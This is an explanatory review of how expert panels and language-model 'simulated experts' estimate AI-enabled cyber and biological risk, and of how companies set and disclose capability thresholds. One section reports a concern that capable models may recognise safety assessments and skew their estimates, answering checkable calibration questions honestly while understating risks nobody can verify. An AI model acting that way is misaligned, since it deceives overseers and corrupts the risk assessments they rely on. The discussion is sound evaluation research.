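The pilot's estimate of 40 to 65 per cent was for a hypothetical model. Such models now exist, and the figure may be too low for them. The experts assumed the model would usually fail at anything harder than the hardest task they saw, but a perfect score doesn't show where a model's abilities stop. If greater ability never makes an attack less likely to succeed, the panel's answer for the hardest task is a minimum, and it is the same minimum whether a model barely completes Cybench or can go far beyond it.

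Both studies also assume that the criminals can use the model without restrictions. Anthropic, however, limited the release of Mythos Preview to trusted cyber defenders. Suppose that one group in five gets hold of such a model, and that the chance of success at that step is 58 per cent for those groups (the pilot's average) and 25 per cent for the rest (the starting figure). The overall chance is then 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × 25, or about 32 per cent. A developer could therefore lower the risk considerably by controlling access, even if the panel is right about what the model can do.

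Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and say the results are more useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree. This caution is fair, because even the comparisons depend on a small panel whose accuracy nobody has checked.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose checking estimates by publishing predictions of cyber trial results before the trials take place, as Parry and colleagues' forecasters did for the laboratory trial. One of their risk models also implies a change in real attacks that could be checked. Once AI can complete BountyBench, it predicts, each criminal syndicate will carry out substantially more attacks that combine data theft with ransomware, enough for security companies to notice. Such an increase would be hard to attribute to a particular level of AI ability, because AI models and criminal habits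 are changing at the same time. But if criminals gained access to AI that can complete BountyBench and no increase followed, that would be good evidence that the estimates were too high.

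## Language models used in place of experts

SaferAI had a human panel judge one of its nine attack scenarios. Murray and colleagues report that such a panel takes weeks or months, and the nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, so SaferAI used a language model in place of the experts for the other eight.

Simulating experts with language models is much faster and cheaper than convening a human panel. A later project, Scalable Delphi, repeated the human panel's exercise with five simulated experts. Each run took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

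### How a simulated panel works

SaferAI wrote five "personas", short descriptions of cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and gave each one to a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It instructed each copy to break a benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and then give final figures. The researchers used only one round because adding a second made little difference to the quality of the estimates. A human specialist then checked all the results for implausible values.

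Scalable Delphi, which shares a developer with SaferAI's study, keeps the two rounds of a Delphi panel but uses a language model to simulate the experts. Its cyber personas are a network defender, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each is given the same evidence and produces an estimate with a reason. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the anonymous answers without recommending a value, and the simulated experts then confirm or revise their estimates.

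Nobody can score these panels on the harm from future AI models, so Scalable Delphi uses two checks that it treats as necessary for any reliable estimator. The panels should make accurate, well-calibrated predictions where the answers can be verified, and their estimates should respond to evidence. The paper also compares the panels with human experts, but treats agreement only as supporting evidence.

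### Predicting benchmark scores

For the first check, the developers hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores and descriptions, and asked it to predict the hidden score. They did this with Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a larger benchmark with 1,507 tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

On Cybench, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were off by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel's by 4.9. When the developers asked the same models to recall the scores without any other information, the errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points. The panels' estimates were therefore based on more than scores recalled from training data.

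The check is still fairly easy, because the panel can see how similar systems performed. Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model, did almost as well as the leading models on two of the three benchmarks. A simulated expert can also give a sensible-sounding reason for a poor prediction. One placed OpenAI's GPT-4o between two models that had scored 22.5 and 38 per cent on Cybench, and predicted about 30. Murray and colleagues give GPT-4o's score in May 2024 as 12.5 per cent.

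Estimating harm is different from predicting benchmark scores. No table lists how many ransomware groups operate at each level of AI ability, so a panel cannot place a new model between two known cases. It has to work out how criminals would respond to capabilities they have never had. A language model's accurate predictions of benchmark scores are evidence of skill at only the first step in linking a test score to a risk.

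### Responding to evidence

Scalable Delphi's predictions of benchmark scores improved as its developers gave the panel more information. The developers also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, then ran it again with measurements made after 2018.

The new measurements covered only a few years and were all within the margin of error of the earlier trend, but they led the GPT-5.1 panel to lower its median estimate for 2300 under high warming from 1,178 millimetres to 941. The developers don't claim that a change of this size is right, and it looks large for a forecast nearly three centuries ahead based on a few more years of data. A panel can pass this check by changing its estimate in response to evidence, even if the change is far too large.

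### Agreeing with human panels

A language model's agreement with human experts is hard to interpret when the experts disagree with one another. In SaferAI's pilot, the estimates of the two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and nobody knows which group was right. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 5 points of Group A's on average, so they must have differed from Group B's by at least 11.6 points on average.

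SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine people on its main panel. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage from an attack, were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70 per cent.

The gaps compound because the risk model multiplies these quantities. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one.

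Scalable Delphi's results show that some language models give lower estimates than experts and others give higher ones, so it would be wrong to assume that all models are cautious and adjust their figures upwards. This table gives the median final estimates for an AI that can do the hardest benchmark task. The last row multiplies the first two, which is only a rough guide because it combines medians.

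| | Figure without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | about 8,400 | about 158,000 |

The two models had the same personas and evidence, but their totals differ by a factor of almost 19. Their written reasons don't explain the difference. Both sets of reasons include the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded ransomware market, but reach very different conclusions about how much those obstacles would hold criminals back.

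### Odd results in SaferAI's simulated estimates

SaferAI's simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent, because under the instructions the imagined AI could do every task up to and including the one described. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may have depended on how relevant the hardest task was to the attack, or that they had ranked the tasks incorrectly. The human experts' estimates rose more smoothly, perhaps because they had seen all the tasks together.

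In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The simulated experts' reasons were that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, Murray and colleagues found that part of the fall occurred because the model tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those for attacks without AI.

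For example, suppose the figures without AI are a lowest value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a highest value of 1,500. SaferAI's formula gives a mean of 400. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help might raise the most likely value to 250 but give a range of only 150 to 400. The mean then falls to about 258, so AI appears to reduce the risk even though the expert expected an increase.

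Mixing human and simulated estimates also makes the scenarios harder to compare. In SaferAI's results, attacks on small companies rise much more than attacks on large ones. According to the paper, the human panel estimated the small-company scenario and language models estimated the rest. Some of the gap may therefore come from who made the estimates rather than from how AI affects the two kinds of company.

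### Five personas with the same errors

A panel is useful partly because its members make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when the analyst averages their answers. If each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n members is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If a panel has five members whose errors are uncorrelated, the variance of their average estimate is a fifth of one member's. If the correlation is 0.8, the variance is 0.84 of one member's, so five opinions are only slightly better than one.

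Nobody has measured this correlation for estimates of harm, but Scalable Delphi's results suggest that it is high among personas on the same model. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, estimates from different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. When the developers repeated SaferAI's pilot with five identical "superforecasters" in place of the specialist personas, the average estimates moved by only 3 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

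SaferAI's simulated experts also varied less than its human ones. A reader could easily mistake the narrower spread for confidence based on agreement among specialists. Scalable Delphi advises against using the final spread to measure uncertainty, and says the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models are better guides.

A simulated panel can settle on a mistake, as happened with one question about ransoms. The worksheet stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000, then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts gave the average among victims who pay, which was the figure the risk model required. Four of the five personas on each language model reasonably read the question as asking them to multiply the two figures, and so started from $165,000.

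The fifth Opus persona had answered $575,000. The mediator then reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the others, and this persona cut its answer to $275,000 on the grounds that it was an outlier. The feedback that is supposed to correct mistakes had removed the only answer based on the intended reading. (The GPT-5.1 persona in the same position kept its answer.)

The developers found the cause in the models' intermediate reasoning, but it was not apparent in the Opus panel's written reasons. After they reworded the question, every persona on both models gave a first estimate within 6 per cent of $550,000. Simulated panels may therefore be an easy way to find ambiguous questions before real experts spend weeks answering them, whether or not the simulated estimates are useful.

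### Weighting models by their past performance

If some language models are better judges than others, organisers could give them calibration questions and weight them accordingly. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this with multiple-choice exam questions. They call their weights "Cooke-style", but they did not use the Classical Model's scores for statistical accuracy and informativeness. Each model's weight depends on the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answers:

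w ∝ exp(average of ln p)

With the standard settings, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so one confident mistake lowers it sharply. A model that gives the correct answer 90 per cent on nine questions and 1 per cent on the tenth has a geometric mean of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for a model that gives it 70 per cent on all ten.

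Zheng and Zhang used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and tested those weights on the rest. This table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options each.

| | Three leading models | Seven models of mixed quality |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 86.0% | 83.8% |
| Weights from calibration questions | 88.0% | 87.8% |
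| Best single model | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Weighting helped more when the models differed in quality, as it does with human experts. On an easier set of questions, weighting the three leading models made almost no difference. Weighting did about as well as using the best model alone, though with seven models it produced fewer confident mistakes (1.8 per cent of answers, compared with 3.3).

These results don't show that the weights would improve estimates of harm, because the calibration and test questions covered the same subjects in the same format, and all had known answers. For AI-enabled threats, organisers have the same trouble finding suitable calibration questions for language models as for people. Weighting also can't remove an error that all the models share, because every weighted average of their answers will contain it.

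### General forecasting skill

The best evidence that language models can judge uncertain events comes from forecasting competitions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports how a team of ten professional forecasters compared with a team of the ten best bots in a test by the forecasting platform Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

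This is a good reason to take AI forecasts seriously. It also suggests that a panel of current models might do better than the panels in SaferAI's study and Scalable Delphi, which relied mainly on 2025 models. But a team of the ten best bots differs from five personas on one model, and the questions were all resolved within months. As with superforecasters, skill at such questions may not carry over to estimating the harm from a capability that doesn't exist yet.

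### Letting models help to set their own limits

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants worried that simulated experts are new and that little evidence supports them. There was also strong interest in testing them, because few people understand both AI and a particular threat. Several of the report's authors work at SaferAI, so the reservations come partly from people who have used the method.

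Jackson and colleagues accept that simulated experts can give coherent and plausible estimates of cyber risk, but say nobody has shown that the estimates are accurate. They also say that the tools used to estimate the risk are built in the same way as the systems being assessed, a problem they call "epistemic circularity".

SaferAI's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on Cybench to define what the best AI of the time could do, then used the same model to estimate how much damage criminals could cause with an AI at that level. Language models had also ranked the BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and a human specialist had checked part of the ranking. If a model fails to identify a way it could help an attacker, its risk estimate will leave that out.

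Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise when they are part of a safety assessment, and that their estimates could become biased or serve other aims. The results so far don't suggest that models consistently understate the danger, since Opus 4.1 gave much higher estimates than the human panel. Calibration questions, which have known answers, would offer limited protection against a model that did, because it could answer them honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the risks that nobody can check.

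Policymakers might not accept a model's estimates even if they are accurate. Jackson and colleagues expect them to be more sceptical of a simulated panel than of a human one, because human experts have an institutional legitimacy that a model lacks. They recommend more validation and expert oversight of automated estimates. A quick check for implausible numbers would not be enough, since the specialist in SaferAI's earlier test underestimated how wrong two of the falsified figures were.

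## How thresholds are set in practice, and what is disclosed about the experts

AI companies write most of the capability thresholds that affect the release of their models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53 and the EU AI Act.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

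The second threshold is more precise, because Anthropic gives examples of the team's budget (millions of dollars), the number of such specialists in the world (hundreds) and the baseline for comparison (the best AI models of 2023). The first depends on how the word "significantly" is interpreted. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI were 14 percentage points more likely to succeed at growing cells, but no more likely to complete all three core tasks. Two specialists could reasonably disagree about whether that help was significant.

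Anthropic does not disclose in the policy how many outside experts helped define these thresholds, how it chose them, whether it paid them or how it resolved their disagreements. Righetti, by comparison, published the number of people who reviewed his risk model, their pay and the spread of their answers. Anthropic revised the second threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", but does not identify in its public log of changes who recommended the revision.

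The policy is clearer about who decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's specialists draft a risk report every three to six months, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The company says it will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. They send their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

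When the experts disagree, executives therefore make the decision, whereas a structured panel would combine the estimates with a formula. This is reasonable because somebody has to answer for the decision and weigh a model's benefits against its risks. But executives could keep that responsibility and still ask each specialist for a private estimate. The board would then see whether a verdict of "not significant" reflected general agreement or a narrow majority.

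Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Companies can use such room for judgement to relax a threshold or to tighten it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects leading companies to change a threshold, or find a way round it, if a model crosses it on a technicality but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. This may produce sensible decisions, but outsiders could no longer predict a company's decision from its published threshold.

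### Cyber thresholds at several companies

Anthropic's current policy has no separate cyber threshold in its main table. The May 2025 version described a dangerous level of cyber ability but assigned no risk level to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that Anthropic sets out tiers of cyber risk in a separate compliance document.

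The Berkeley researchers also compared other companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026. The last column of this table lists wording that a specialist would have to interpret.

| Company and level | What the model can do | Wording left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks | "reasonably hardened targets" |
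| Google DeepMind, Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm | "severe scale" |
| Amazon, Critical | Help a moderately skilled attacker to find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | "material uplift" |
| Microsoft, High | Help a low- to medium-skilled attacker to carry out highly disruptive attacks | "meaningful uplift" |

Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill, which makes it easier to decide whom to recruit for a trial. Google DeepMind's wording also requires estimating how many attacks would happen and how much damage they would do, the kind of quantities SaferAI's experts disagreed about most. Meta bases its cyber thresholds on outcomes and threat scenarios. In January, xAI had no numerical cyber threshold and relied on training its models to refuse harmful requests, while Nvidia and Cohere acknowledged cyber risk without specifying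 a threshold.

The Berkeley researchers conclude that company thresholds are typically not based on specific threat models. Without a threat model, a panel cannot judge whether help is "material", because that depends on the attacker's goal, target and other tools.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its thresholds because of what it expected to happen. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and the company counts it as met in either of two cases:

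1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. The company observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the earlier rate, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain in one year, far more than an 18-fold gain.

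In the second case, Anthropic must also judge what the rate would be without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. It must compare the new rate with this expected rate and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before a planned stock market listing. On 9 November, in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a second amendment the next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".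 Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the research is heading.

Acting on a forecast makes sense because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and a company that waited for proof of a doubling might find out too late to prepare. But the definition sets no minimum probability for "expecting" a doubling. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a doubling within a year at 20, 40, 55, 60 and 90 per cent. The median is 55 per cent, so the company "expects" a doubling if the word means more likely than not, but not if it means at least a two-in-three chance.

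METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided outside evidence about the threshold. METR's researchers studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

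That resembles the doubling in the policy, but the two measures differ. Well-specified tasks may show faster improvement than AI capabilities as a whole, which would make METR's figure too high for this purpose. But AI may already have been speeding up research a year earlier, in which case METR's comparison would understate the increase over a world without AI help.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed this threshold. A finding about future models leaves it unclear whether that requirement already applies. The trust can request a review in any case.

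### What governments have specified

Some governments have used a simpler threshold, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set its reporting requirements at 10²⁶. Regulators can apply such thresholds without a panel, because developers can count the operations. Choosing the number still takes judgement about what a model trained with that much computation could do, and critics say that governments have given little evidence for their choices.

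The EU's Code of Practice lets companies use expert interviews for the risk scenarios it requires, but those interviews don't have to include private estimates, calibration questions or a rule for combining answers.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, governments aimed to define the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without adequate safeguards, and asked companies, academics and civil society for input. According to the Berkeley researchers, nobody had published an authoritative and universally accepted set by January 2026. They describe existing government thresholds as vague or high-level.

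### What specialists want from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports experts' views on how thresholds should work. The researchers, from Oxford, GovAI and the OECD's AI policy group, invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. Most invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers at universities, companies and other institutions. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

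Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). This table gives the average ratings for four types of threshold. A "red line" is a capability that is unacceptable regardless of the safeguards.

| Type of threshold | Should exist | A use that respondents supported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.13 | Showing when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) |
| Risk | 1.07 | Informing decisions about deployment (1.22) |
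| Red line | 1.01 | Pausing development and deployment once a model crosses it (1.27) |
| Training computation | 0.28 | Picking out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68) |

Respondents gave only mild support (0.56) to using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had recommended a few months before the survey. They gave an average rating of exactly zero to a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust current estimates of risk.

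Respondents had clearer views about who should set thresholds. Having AI companies set them alone scored −1.43, the lowest rating in the survey, and having governments set them alone scored −0.42. Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. Respondents still wanted companies to contribute (1.12), so they objected to companies having sole control, not to their involvement.

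Schuett and colleagues also report differences between people in the private sector and everyone else. People in the private sector averaged 0.5 on whether companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while the others averaged 1.33. This comparison may involve only 12 people from the private sector and 33 others, because the averages the paper reports for such differences are all multiples of 1/12 for the private sector and 1/33 for the others.

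The survey has other limits. The researchers never asked respondents directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and they accept that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Some wording was also ambiguous. Respondents strongly favoured "future-proof" thresholds, but the term could mean thresholds that never need to change or ones that regulators update often.

A survey like this is good evidence of what a group of specialists would accept. Most of its questions are about what people should do, so the answers cannot be checked against later events. A regulator could use the results to decide who sits on a panel, but not which test score is dangerous.

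### What 272 experts thought was likely

A larger survey did ask for probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. The participants included academics, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

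From a list of 24 risks, experts judged those in their own fields. For each risk, they distributed probability across five levels of harm over the next five years, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures and then assuming they took "pragmatic" ones. Without new measures, the average probability of catastrophe was 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and about the same for dangerous capabilities in general. With pragmatic measures, both fell to 12 per cent.

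These figures are far higher than the 0.3 per cent that biology experts gave for a major human-caused epidemic in 2028, partly because catastrophe was defined broadly. The definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to things like democracy and privacy. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime of all kinds already costs the world about $500 billion a year. An expert who thought AI would be responsible for many ordinary frauds could therefore predict a "catastrophe" without expecting any single disaster.

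Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms and safeguards in mind, and they describe their results as a summary of beliefs that nobody has calibrated against real frequencies. They still argue that society needs much stronger safeguards, noting that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. They may be right, but they are treating an average of untested opinions as a measurement of risk.

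Experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10 per cent or more. The researchers warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because the risks are probably linked. Assuming independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸ or more, which is at least about 85 per cent. The researchers did not ask anyone for the combined probability.

The study is more useful as a guide to priorities, although the experts' priorities depended on how the question was asked. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common category, but only 27 per cent chose it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth for severity. An organisation deciding which threats to study first would learn from both lists and from the experts' written reasons.

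### A threshold stated as a probability

The Berkeley researchers want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. They propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected events with a probability for each event given the ones that lead to it. The analyst updates the probabilities as new evidence comes in. The researchers' case study is AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages. They do not propose a single definitive threshold.

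A small example with invented figures shows how such a network turns a test result into a risk. Suppose experts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model can write highly persuasive fraudulent messages. They estimate that a campaign succeeds 10 per cent of the time if the model has this ability and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Before any test, the chance of success is

0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.044, or 4.4 per cent

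The model then passes a test that 90 per cent of capable models would pass, along with 20 per cent of models that lack the ability. The updated probability that it has the ability is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

This raises the campaign's chance of success to about 7.3 per cent. If the threshold were 6 per cent, the model would have crossed it. But if the experts thought that half of the weaker models would pass the test, the result would be 5.5 per cent, below the threshold.

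The network makes this dependence visible, so a critic can challenge one number without rejecting the whole assessment. Analysts still need expert judgement where data are missing, and a precise-looking answer could hide how uncertain the inputs are. They would need to carry the experts' ranges through the calculation as well as their best guesses.

Real incidents can supply some of the evidence. The Berkeley researchers describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in about a month in 2025. Later that year, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Unlike benchmarks, such cases show that some attackers can use AI in practice, but they provide little evidence of how often others tried and failed.

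### Conflicts of interest

Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey were very concerned about conflicts of interest. They rated the statement that such conflicts can influence how thresholds are set at 1.54, the second-highest rating of the 98 statements, and the concern that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold at 1.44. A company that finds its own model dangerous may have to delay a product or pay for new safeguards.

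Companies sometimes have an incentive to disclose. A company that is about to sell shares must warn investors about risks, but it may also want to show them how fast its technology is improving. Anthropic did both when it announced that it had met its research threshold.

Excluding everyone with an interest would rule out many of the few suitable experts, because they work for AI companies or depend on access to their models. Even an independent group can depend on the companies. Chan and Huamani report that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. That is a weaker tie than a fee, though a reviewer might still worry that harsh criticism would end the access.

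Anthropic has fairly strict rules for the formal reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved, including their managers, may have a financial interest in the company. The individuals may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy does not apply these rules to the experts who help define thresholds or to the "trusted external parties" who comment on drafts. Those people could have more influence than a reviewer because they help decide what counts as dangerous before any review begins.

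Saeri and colleagues disclosed more. They state that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for their study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis. They also state that some panelists may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy. Many panelists are named as co-authors, but their individual answers remain anonymous. This protects people who want to disagree with an employer, but it also prevents readers from checking whether panelists with commercial ties gave lower estimates.

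### Secrecy and outside checking

Some secrecy about threats is justified. The Forecasting Research Institute and Righetti had good reason to withhold sensitive details about engineered pathogens. Publishing test questions could also let developers train models to pass or fail them.

Companies also withhold information for competitive reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions can be justified on safety as well as commercial grounds, since helping rivals move faster might increase the overall risk. Readers cannot tell how much weight each motive had, because they cannot see what the company removed.

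The case for openness is that people outside a company can find errors that insiders miss or prefer to ignore. If the evidence is secret, readers have to trust the company's or the reviewer's conclusion. Schuett and colleagues note that much of the work on threat models is not public, and that companies often don't clearly explain why crossing a given threshold would create a significant risk.

One compromise is to let a reviewer see the secret material and tell the public how much depends on it. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Under Anthropic's own review rules, reviewers similarly receive a nearly complete report and publish comments on it, including whether they think the redactions are reasonable. But the company's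 executives, its board or the trust decides whether a report is redacted heavily enough to make a review compulsory.

Secrecy about hazards does not justify withholding information about the experts, because a company could publish how many specialists it consulted, their fields, how it chose and paid them, and how widely their estimates varied without describing any step of an attack. It could still withhold the names of people whom someone seeking dangerous knowledge might target.
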